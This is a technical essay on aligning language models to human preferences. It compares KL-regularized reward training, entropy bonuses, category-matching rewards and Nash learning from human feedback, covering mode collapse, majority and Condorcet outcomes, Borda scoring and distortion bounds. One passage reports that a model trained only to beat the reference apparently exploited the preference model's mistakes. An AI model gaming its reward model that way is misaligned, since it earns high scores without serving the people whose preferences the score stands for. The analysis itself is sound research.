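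A 60/40 split between A and B is also ambiguous. It could mean that 60% of people always prefer A, that everyone wavers between the two, or that raters make mistakes. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and the researchers note that much of this may be noise. A policy that matched the ratings would reproduce that noise. They got the best results with an entropy weight between β and 1, but they chose it for the quality and variety of the text, so we can't infer from it how much of the disagreement was genuine. Raters also compare texts, and they may well prefer a clear argument for a position they oppose to a muddled one for a position they support.

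### Does a KL penalty preserve variety?

A developer might give up on exact proportions and only want the model to keep producing several good answers. Two papers seem to disagree about whether a KL penalty achieves this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one or a few outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the exact solution to the penalized objective is often a collapsed policy.

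Both are right, because they define collapse differently. The proof shows only that every response keeps some probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all the high-reward responses are likely. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 10^43. The worse response still has a positive probability, but in practice it will never be sampled.

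They also dispute the popular explanation that the loss of variety comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Minimizing KL(π‖target), the "reverse" direction, tends to fit one peak of the target when the policy is too simple to cover them all. A flexible policy can fit every peak using either direction, so its variety depends on whether the target has several peaks. That depends mainly on β, the rewards and the anchor.

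Training can collapse to a single output even when the exact optimum doesn't. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With equal rewards, the exact optimum keeps the original model's odds, so the runs that settled on 2 can't have reached it.

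*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to the policy learning from its own samples. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still. The proposed remedy divides each reward by how often the outcome appears, so that each outcome's share becomes proportional to its reward. On a grid with four equally good regions, this reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The remedy wouldn't work directly with Bradley–Terry scores, because they have no natural zero. Scores of 0.405 for A and 0 for B describe the same preferences as 1.405 and 1, but A's share would be 100% with the first pair and 58% with the second.

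Another possible cause is the collapse Dymetman warned of in networks that can't represent the exact optimum. In his example with three correct answers, one imperfect policy might be right 93% of the time and keep the correct answers in nearly their original proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, which is within the usual range.

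GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold to cancel the anchor's effect on their relative probabilities, so the optimum gives each of them the same probability. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. On creative prompts, the better of two versions averaged 4.62 functionally distinct answers, against 3.88 for a comparable standard method. On a measure of variety in meaning, it scored 0.193 and the standard method 0.192, both below the original model's 0.220. Giving each string equal probability also fails the paraphrase test, for the same reason that the entropy bonus does.

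Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to reverse KL. They add a term that pushes the policy's relative preferences within each group of sampled solutions towards shares based on reward. Measured against near-optimal solutions, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% on text versions of hard optimization problems such as route planning, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual versions. These gains don't establish what causes collapse, because the added term also changes the target, and in practice it uses squared error instead of forward KL. The term also averages log-probabilities over the length of each solution, which avoids penalizing long solutions but means that the shares in the formula aren't the rates at which the policy produces those solutions.

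### Matching categories of answers

A developer who wants answers in particular proportions can specify those proportions directly. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to a prompt, sorts them into categories, and rewards answers from categories that appear less often than the target requires. In the simplest version, the reward is the category's target share minus its observed share. Paraphrases in the same category count together, so the method passes the paraphrase test.

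The researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. They started from models that used all five about equally, and applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 for diverging from those starting models. When they rewarded only correctness, the models still drifted mostly to Chinese on one mathematics dataset, Spanish on the other and Python for programming.

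The exact optimum would not have done this, because with such a small β it is close to the starting model restricted to correct answers. If the model were right 90% of the time in one language and 80% in another, the odds between them would be only 9 to 8. So the anchor had the desired proportions, but training did not preserve them, even though the exact optimum nearly would have.

The category reward produced a close match. The researchers measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and 0.693 for distributions that don't overlap. When the target was equal use of the five languages, typical values were below 0.005 on the easier mathematics problems and below 0.008 on the harder ones. Accuracy was between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone, partly because some targets moved the model away from its best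 languages. The method also can't restore a category that has disappeared from the samples, and in some runs a category that should have appeared regularly fell below 2%.

For the question about income inequality, a developer could use the survey's 55, 20, 15 and 10% as the target, so neither the reward model nor the anchor would have to supply the proportions. Sorting the answers by policy would be harder than telling Spanish from Hindi, since many sensible answers recommend two of the policies.

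## What happens to majority preferences in an anchored preference game?

Preference matching reproduces the split among raters. A developer might instead want the policy to follow the majority, so that the model gives A whenever most raters prefer A to B. Training on a reward with a small β can do this when there are only two responses. With three or more, the highest-scoring response may be one that most raters would vote against.

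*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. But red beats green by five votes to none, so if raters compare all the pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives red a score about 0.31 higher than blue. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although 60% actually prefer blue.

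Red has a higher score than blue, but removing green would reverse their order without changing anyone's opinion of red or blue. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on which responses the raters compared.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

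### Playing for votes

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, does without scores. It trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then play a game in which each proposes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is its chance of being preferred:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

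The two payoffs always add up to 1, so a gain for one player is a loss for the other. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself. An equilibrium policy is therefore one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Kreweras described this solution in voting theory in the 1960s, and Fishburn analysed it in 1984 under the name maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of the preference game without a regularizer is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, because a policy that sometimes gave any other response would lose more than half its comparisons against the winner. In the three-way cycle, the lottery gives each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Maximal lotteries also pass the paraphrase test without an anchor.

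To check the theory, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained small language models on 2,048 simulated comparisons between colours. With the five voters' preferences, the model trained on a reward almost always answered red, and the one trained by self-play in the preference game almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both models answered blue. With cyclic preferences, the reward-trained model settled on a single colour, while the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time.

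Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits a diverse population better than a reward does. They imagine three groups of people, each of which has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. When the groups are almost equal in size, a tiny change in their sizes can switch the reward-maximizing policy from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2, but it barely changes the equilibrium.

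A stable policy can still represent groups out of proportion to their size. Suppose the first group makes up 23% of the population and the other two 38% each. By Munos and colleagues' formula, the equilibrium gives response 2 38% of the time and response 3 only 23%. The smallest group therefore sees its favoured response more often than the third group sees its own. When there are only two responses, a majority of 51% gets its preferred response every time.

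### Adding the anchor

These results are for the game without a regularizer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that a KL penalty in reward-based training leaves the policy partway towards a pretrained model that nobody has aligned. The same objection applies to the preference game as people usually play it, because Munos and colleagues penalize both players for departing from the reference model:

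P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref)

The first player maximizes this and the second minimizes it. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state its defining condition in terms of log-probabilities, which amounts to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

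This is the soft response from earlier sections, with a response's win rate against the policy itself in place of its reward.

Like other zero-sum games with a KL penalty, an anchored preference game has only one equilibrium, even if preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues prove this by supposing there are two. The win rates then cancel, leaving only the divergences between the two policies. These must add up to zero, so the policies are the same.

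Their algorithm, Nash-MD, finds this equilibrium by repeating two steps. It first blends the current policy with the reference model by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. It then makes each response more likely according to how often it beats the blend:

π_next(y) ∝ π_blend(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_blend))

Here η is the step size, and the reference model's weight in the blend is ηβ. Playing against the blend keeps the policy from cycling, so the latest policy converges. After T steps, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

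### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. They trained a preference model on 92,820 comparisons, then trained several policies for 10,000 steps each. They chose β = 0.008 for the game, after trying four values between 0.005 and 0.02, and β = 0.05 for an ordinary reward-trained model. At β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the convergence bound is 12.5 nats, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. The language-model version also replaces the exact update with gradient steps and sets the weight of the blend separately.

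A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged the results and preferred the best Nash-MD model to the reward-trained one 59.8% of the time. A model trained only against copies of itself won 48.9% of its comparisons with the reward-trained model. A model trained only to beat the fixed reference model did so in 94.3% of comparisons, but beat the reward-trained model in just 14.8%. Munos and colleagues suspect that the model trained only to beat the reference had learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes.

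They say the experiment wasn't meant to show that one approach is better, since the preference and reward models differ in quality. The experiment also provides little evidence about majorities, because the judge was a single model and nobody checked whether the policies gave the responses that most people preferred.

### When the majority loses

Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A to B, and the reference model gives A 10% of the time. A beats B 60% of the time and ties with itself, while B loses to A and ties with itself. Whatever the opponent does, A's win rate is therefore 0.1 higher than B's, and the odds on A are

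π*(A)/π*(B) = (1/9) exp(0.1/β)

Without the anchor, the equilibrium always gives A, but with it, A is the less likely response whenever β is above about 0.046. The policy gives A 23% of the time at β = 0.1 and 11% of the time at β = 1, which is only slightly more often than the reference model does.

A larger majority has a limited effect, because a win rate can't exceed 1. Even if everybody preferred A, its advantage would be only 0.5, and A would still be the less likely response at any β above 0.23. At β = 1, a unanimous preference for A would raise its share from 10% to 15%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a unanimous preference implies an unlimited difference in reward, which would outweigh any anchor that gives A a nonzero probability.

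Even at the β of 0.008 used in the experiment, the anchor can outweigh a 60% majority. Such a majority multiplies the odds on A by about 270,000, compared with about 3,300 for a reward-trained policy at β = 0.05. But in the earlier example about length, 20 extra tokens made a text about a million times less likely under the reference model. If 60% preferred the longer of two such texts, that text would still get only about 20% of their combined probability.

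The anchored game does offer one guarantee to a Condorcet winner. Since the equilibrium policy wins half its comparisons with itself, its defining condition can be rewritten as

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp((P(y ≻ π*) − ½)/β + KL(π*‖π_ref))

A Condorcet winner is preferred at least half the time against any policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 1. The equilibrium therefore produces a Condorcet winner at least as often as the reference model does.

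Reward-based training has no such floor. With the five voters, an even anchor and β = 0.1, training on the fitted scores cuts blue's share from 33% to less than 5% and raises red's to 95%. The anchored game gives blue 64%, red 31% and green 5%. But in the game too, red is more likely than blue when β is above about 0.43. The opponent then plays green more than a fifth of the time, so red gains more from its unanimous win over green than it loses to blue.

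### A cycle with a lopsided anchor

Suppose the reference model for the three people whose majorities form a cycle gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The last column of the table shows how often people would prefer the best possible challenger to the policy.

| β | A | B | C | Best challenger's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 8.9% | 11.3% | 61.8% |
| 0.1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 59.4% |
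| 0.05 | 44.9% | 13.2% | 41.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.01 | 33.8% | 29.0% | 37.2% | 50.8% |
| No anchor | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Each response is one person's favourite, and the three people's votes count equally. But at β = 0.1, the person who likes A best gets their favourite more than nine times as often as the person who likes B best. C appears less than half as often as A, although two of the three people prefer C to A. In every row with an anchor, the best challenger is a policy that always gives C.

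The anchor also has indirect effects. The reference model gives B and C the same probability, 10%, but the high probability it gives A helps C, which beats A, and hurts B, which loses to A. At β = 0.1, B's share is below 10%. At β = 0.01, C has become more common than A. One therefore can't tell from the policy's most common response which response was most likely under the reference model.

### Does a different payoff help?

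In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider games without a regularizer in which the payoff is Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), a function of the chance of winning. Assuming no exact ties, these games always select a Condorcet winner when there is one if and only if Ψ is at least Ψ(½) for a majority and strictly less than Ψ(½) for a minority. A learned preference model can therefore be badly wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it gets the direction right and scores a response as even with itself.

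When there is no Condorcet winner, one can still ask the policy to stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside it. For a Ψ that is continuous at ½, this requires one more condition:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½)

One side must lose whatever the other gains from a majority. Both the win rate t and its log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), meet this requirement. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't meet it, because their predictions for the same pair in the two possible orders don't have to add up to 1.

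This robustness disappears once there is an anchor, because the policy then depends on the size of the payoff relative to the penalty. Without an anchor, the policy in the 60/40 example selects A whether the payoff is the win rate or the log-odds. With the 10/90 anchor and β = 0.1, it selects A 23% of the time using the win rate and 86.5% of the time using the log-odds. A preference model that exaggerates or understates majorities would also shift the result.

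Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth Ψ makes the equilibrium match preferences in Xiao and colleagues' sense, with each response appearing as often as people would choose it. They allow the payoff for a pair of different responses to be any smooth function f of the ratio x between their target probabilities. All ties must have the same payoff C, and neither f nor C may depend on n, the number of possible responses. If the target policy is to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every response the opponent could give. Shifting a little probability between two responses then shows that f must satisfy

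f(x) + x f′(x) = constant

The solutions have the form f(x) = a/x + b. Substituting this into the requirement of equal payoffs gives b = C + (n − 1)a, so f depends on n unless a = 0. If a = 0, every payoff is the same and every policy is an equilibrium. For a language model, n is enormous and nobody knows which strings to count.

Shi and colleagues (2025) left games with a regularizer to future work, but suggested that regularization might be crucial for matching preferences. The answer is simple in at least one case, the anchored game that Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) study in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The payoff in this game is the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's choice doesn't affect which response is best. The game therefore splits into two separate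 reward problems, and its solution is the ordinary anchored policy, which matches preferences when the anchor is uniform and β = 1.

The impossibility result therefore doesn't extend to all regularized games. But this solution needs the same uniform anchor that made Xiao and colleagues' models write nonsense. With the win rate as the payoff, no single β matches every preference split, even with only two responses, since a 60/40 split requires a β of 0.247 and a 90/10 split requires 0.182. Shi and colleagues point out that it isn't yet clear what a matching policy should be if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

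### Who is the opponent?

Both players have the same objective, which is to be preferred by a randomly chosen person, so they don't represent two sides of a disagreement, such as a majority and a minority. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the learner controls both players and that developers deploy only the first player's policy. The minority's views count as votes in the payoff.

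The opponent is easier to understand as a possible challenger. Whatever policy a developer proposes, someone could suggest another and call a vote. Without a regularizer, the equilibrium is a policy that no challenger can defeat in such a vote.

The penalty on the opponent changes this test. At the anchored equilibrium, every challenger π′ satisfies

P(π′ ≻ π*) ≤ ½ + β [KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π*‖π_ref)]

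A challenger further from the reference model than the current policy therefore needs more than a simple majority to displace it, and the extra share of votes grows with the difference in distance. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, a challenger that always gives A would win 57.7% of the vote but would need more than 72.3% to displace the equilibrium policy. This resembles the supermajority that many constitutions require for an amendment, with the reference model as the status quo.

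If the game penalized only the first player, then in the cycle at β = 0.1 that player would give A 40% of the time, B 33% and C 27%, instead of 63%, 7% and 30%, because an opponent with no penalty could freely exploit the excess of A. The best challenger would win 51.1% of the vote instead of 59.4%. So most of the anchored policy's weakness comes from penalizing the opponent, and a much smaller part from penalizing the policy itself.

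Penalizing both the policy and its challengers keeps the game symmetric, so a developer can train one large model against itself instead of training two. It also keeps both close to the texts that the preference model can judge accurately.

That second reason supports some restraint on challengers, but it concerns how far to trust the preference model, not how much anyone values the status quo, so it would call for a smaller β as the preference model improved. A constitution's supermajority rule usually has some agreement behind it, but the raters here only compared pairs of summaries, and nobody asked them how large a majority should be needed to move away from the reference model.

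## How well does an anchored policy serve the people who were asked?

Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better, and a developer who trains one policy for everybody has to settle the disagreement. The preference game does this by a vote between policies, while reward-based training does it earlier, by fitting one score per response to everyone's choices. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the disagreement is real, fitting a reward amounts to using a voting rule, though developers usually describe it as estimation.

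### The voting rule inside a reward model

The rule is the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from those used in the comparisons.

To see why, suppose there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score. Write μ(z) for how often response z comes up for comparison, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for the Bradley–Terry formula. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) can't improve the predictions. This happens only when the average win rate that the model predicts for y equals its actual average win rate:

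Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and rises with it, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward. The identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to raters with different preferences.

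In the earlier example with five voters, blue beat red by three votes to two, but red got the higher reward. If the three colours are drawn for comparison equally often, and a colour drawn against itself counts as a tie, the Borda scores are 0.63 for red, 0.57 for blue and 0.30 for green. But red's reward is higher than blue's only if green makes up more than a fifth of the colours drawn, and blue's is higher if green makes up less.

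Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours responses acceptable to many people over responses that divide them, and mention the old complaint that this rewards blandness. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Responses are then ranked by how many majority contests they win, which would put blue first.

These results assume that every response can have its own score. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

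### Raters determine the change, and the anchor the starting point

Dividing the formula for the anchored policy by the anchor gives

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Since Z is the same for every response, the ratio π*/π_ref ranks responses by Borda score, but the policy may rank them differently. The table uses the five voters' fitted rewards, with β = 1 and an anchor that gives green 80% of the time.

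| Colour | Borda score | Anchor | Policy | Policy divided by anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.63 | 10% | 29% | 2.90 |
| Blue | 0.57 | 10% | 21% | 2.14 |
| Green | 0.30 | 80% | 50% | 0.62 |

Red's probability grows by the largest factor and green's shrinks, as the Borda scores require. All five voters prefer red to green, but the policy still gives green half the time.

The raters determine only how much each response's probability grows relative to the others. If the anchor gave red 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, blue would fall to 3.9% instead of doubling, because red has a higher reward than blue and would already have most of the probability. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves the same ranking result for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without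 a separate reward model.

### From votes to benefits

A vote doesn't show how much the voter cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore judge a policy by the average utility that people get from it. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(s(u(y) − u(y′)))

Here s is the choice sharpness, which is the same for everyone. At s = 4.6, a person choosing between a response worth 1 to them and one worth 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

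Suppose about 19% of people get a utility of 1 from A and nothing from B, while the other 81% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. At s = 4.6, the minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority votes for B only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. The vote is a tie, even though the average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.08 for B.

Now suppose there are 99 responses like B and one like A. Every comparison is a coin toss, so if each person makes only one, no method can find A. Choosing at random gives A 1% of the time and delivers less than half the average utility that A would. Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a method delivers its distortion. By making the majority's utility smaller and the list of responses longer, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

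(s/2)(1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s)

even with unlimited raters. At s = 4.6 this is 2.34. It is only 1.08 at s = 1, but 5.0 at s = 10, so people who choose more consistently are harder to serve. When s is small, the chance of a vote rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so the vote shares carry information about how much people care. When s is large, a mild preference and a strong one produce nearly the same votes. The disadvantage of a small s is that the votes are noisier, so a method needs more of them.

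The ratio depends on utilities being comparable between people, which is a strong assumption if some raters are more careful than others. It also depends on what counts as zero utility. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, even the worst policy would have a ratio of at most 2, which is better than the guarantee of 2.34.

More information about each person can get around the lower bound. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as a further sign of how much they care, and shows that this reduces the distortion to 1 in its model.

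### Why Nash learning has a guarantee

For anchored policies, Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence from the reference model to τ and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. Both players in their version of Nash learning must also stay within it. They prove that this version's distortion is at most (s/2)(1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s). This matches the lower bound, so no method can offer a better guarantee from one comparison per person. The result holds for any anchor and any limit, however the developer chooses the pairs, provided that every pair comes up sometimes.

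The proof is short. The logistic curve σ has a slope of 1/4 at zero and flattens on both sides. Its average slope between 0 and s is ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s, which is less than 1/4. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(s(u − v)) − ½ ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv)

If u is at least as large as v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left-hand side is at most s(u − v)/4. Replacing v/4 with the smaller ℓv can only raise this bound. If u is smaller than v, the curve lies below the straight line between its values at −s and 0, so the left-hand side is at most sℓ(u − v). Replacing ℓu with the larger u/4 can only raise this bound.

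Let π_N be the equilibrium policy, π_best the policy within the limit that has the highest average utility, and U(π) the average utility of a policy. The right-hand side of the inequality is linear in the utilities, so averaging over people and responses gives

P(π_N ≻ π_best) − ½ ≤ s(U(π_N)/4 − ℓU(π_best))

At equilibrium, no policy within the limit wins more than half its comparisons against π_N, and π_best is one of those policies. The left-hand side therefore can't be negative, which means that

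U(π_best)/U(π_N) ≤ 1/(4ℓ)

This is the bound above. The developer doesn't need to know what π_best is, because the equilibrium policy does at least as well as every policy within the limit. The argument also works for any closed, convex set of allowed policies, not just one defined by KL divergence.

A policy can meet a guarantee about average utility and still leave many people with nothing. Suppose 51% of people get 1 from A and nothing from B, and the other 49% get the reverse. Without an anchor, Nash learning always gives A, so 49% of people get nothing. The average utility is 0.51, the best any single policy can do, so the distortion ratio is 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs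 to. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the paper's method.

### How a reward can favour the wrong response

Reward-based training without an anchor gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that this method's distortion is at least about s when s is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that when people rank all the options, the Borda count's distortion is at most twice the Nash bound. At s = 4.6, this limit is 4.69.

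An anchor can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this using an example with three kinds of response. Here is a version with s = 4.6 and a minority of 4%.

| Response | Utility for the 4% | Utility for the 96% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |

C is the best response, but suppose the anchor almost never gives it and splits its probability evenly between A and B. With a KL limit of 1, the policy can't make C common, but it can choose freely between A and B. It should choose A, which is worth five times as much on average and would win 70% of direct comparisons with B.

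Now suppose C makes up 99% of the responses drawn for comparison. Almost all the evidence about A and B then comes from their contests with C. The majority chooses A over C only 2.7% of the time and B over C only 1% of the time. The minority chooses B over C 99% of the time, but is indifferent between A and C. Overall, B wins 4.9% of its contests with C, and A wins 4.6%. B therefore gets a slightly higher reward than A, and the policy that maximizes reward within the limit gives B almost every time.

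In the original proof, the minority is a fraction 10/(10 + e^s) of the population. This fraction and B's average utility both shrink roughly in proportion to e^−s, while A's average utility falls only roughly in proportion to 1/s. At s = 10, the minority is about one person in 2,200, and A's average utility is about 220 times B's. RLHF's distortion can therefore grow exponentially with s, while Nash learning's grows only linearly. Nash learning avoids the mistake because, within the limit, its opponent can play A but hardly ever C.

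The example works only with an extreme anchor. In the 4% version, B's reward is only about 0.026 higher than A's, while C's is about 3 higher than B's. With a penalty of β = 0.01, the policy favours B over A by about 14 to 1, but the same penalty multiplies the odds of C against B by about 10^130. Unless the anchor's odds on C are smaller than one in 10^130, the policy will mostly produce C, which is the best response anyway. The example therefore requires raters to see C nearly all the time while the reference model practically never produces it.

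In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, which caps extreme scores during training. For a representative range of regularization strengths, the distortion is roughly proportional to sB, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the comparisons to its probability under the reference model. When the comparisons come from the reference model, the distortion is at most a constant times s.

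Gölz and colleagues left that last case open, and the newer result largely answers their question in favour of RLHF. It doesn't settle the size of the constant or show that RLHF without clipping would do as well. The earlier lower bound of about s also applies when the comparisons come from the reference model, so Nash learning still has the better guarantee when s is large.

How the developer pairs the responses also matters. Gölz and colleagues construct a sequence of options for three people, starting with one that is worth 1/3 to each. At each step, they reduce the utility of the person who likes the current option most to zero and give each of the other two slightly less than half of what that person lost. At s = 4.6, the second option is worth 0 to one person and 0.49 to each of the others. People prefer it to the first 50.7% of the time, but its average utility is 0.326 instead of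 0.333. After two more steps the average is 0.27, and it eventually approaches zero.

If raters almost always compare neighbouring options, each option gets a higher reward than the one before. With a uniform reference model and a KL limit too loose to matter, the distortion of RLHF then has no upper limit at any s, even though all the options except the first and last come up equally often. A close match between how often responses appear in the comparisons and in the reference model is therefore not enough to limit the distortion if the developer pairs responses selectively.

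### From a limit to a penalty

Developers usually apply a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, but the Nash guarantee still holds. The inequality for challengers in the previous section implies that a policy can win more than half its comparisons with the penalized equilibrium policy only if it is further from the anchor. The penalized policy is therefore also an equilibrium of the game with a limit equal to its own distance from the anchor, so the proof above applies. At s = 4.6, its average utility is at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of the highest that any policy no further from the anchor could achieve, whatever β is. Gölz and colleagues prove the same equivalence between limits and penalties for RLHF.

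### Compared with which policies?

The guarantee compares the policy only with others at most as far from the anchor, and these may all be bad. Suppose everybody gets a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the reference model outputs A 1% of the time. With s = 4.6 and β = 1, the anchored Nash policy outputs A 1.6% of the time. No policy as close to the anchor outputs A more often, so the ratio in the guarantee is 1, the best possible. But people get an average utility of only 0.016, while always outputting A would give them 1.

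Gölz and colleagues were aware of this kind of problem when they defined distortion. They fix the KL limit in advance so that every method faces the same benchmark. In a footnote, they consider letting the benchmark depend on how far each method's policy ends up from the reference model. They reject the idea because a method that always returned the reference model would have a distance of zero, so it would be compared only with itself and get a perfect score.

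The guarantee for penalized Nash learning still uses a benchmark of this kind, because a penalty doesn't set the policy's distance from the reference model in advance. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference model and the set of competing policies shrinks towards it, so the guarantee remains true but becomes less informative. A fixed limit on the distance makes the benchmark independent of the method, but the developer still chooses the limit, and with a limit of zero every method has a distortion of 1.

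The total loss is therefore the product of two ratios. The first compares the best policy overall with the best policy near the anchor, and the second compares that nearby policy with the one training produces. In the example with A and B, the first ratio is about 62 and the second is 1. The bounds on distortion limit only the second ratio. Better information from raters, such as response times, can't reduce the first, because it depends on how far the developer lets the policy move and how good the policies near the anchor are. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantees for separate groups have the same restriction, since they compare each group's results with the best fixed policy for that group within the same distance of the same anchor.

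## Does the intended solution return when the regularizer is weakened?

If the anchor's influence is only a side effect of the method, a developer should be able to remove it by weakening the regularizer. The developer can solve the same problem with smaller and smaller β, or keep β fixed and solve the regularized problem repeatedly, using each solution as the next anchor. In zero-sum games, both approaches lead to an equilibrium of the intended game. But when that game has several equilibria, the original anchor still affects which one the players reach.

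### Shrinking β

The first route works in principle, because the bounds given earlier imply that the loss in a one-player problem and the exploitability in a zero-sum game are at most proportional to β. But in training, a smaller β weakens the pull that keeps the policies from cycling, so the solution takes longer to find.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known convergence rates for zero-sum games. If the developer fixes a small β in advance to suit the planned length of the run, halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many training steps, but the guarantee covers only the final policy. If β shrinks during training, the guarantee covers every step, but halving the error takes about sixteen times as many steps.

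Sokota and colleagues tested both routes with an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Each update raises the player's payoff while penalizing distance from the current policy and from an anchor called the magnet. With a fixed magnet and a fixed β, the policies converge quickly to the regularized equilibrium. The researchers then shrank β in some runs and let the magnet trail behind the current policy in others. On four small games, including two simplified versions of poker, both variants roughly matched or beat counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving poker, though an improved version of that method, CFR+, did best.

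### Moving the anchor

The second route has three steps:

1. Choose an anchor, usually the initial policy.
2. Solve the regularized game with this anchor and a fixed β.
3. Make the solution the new anchor and return to step 2.

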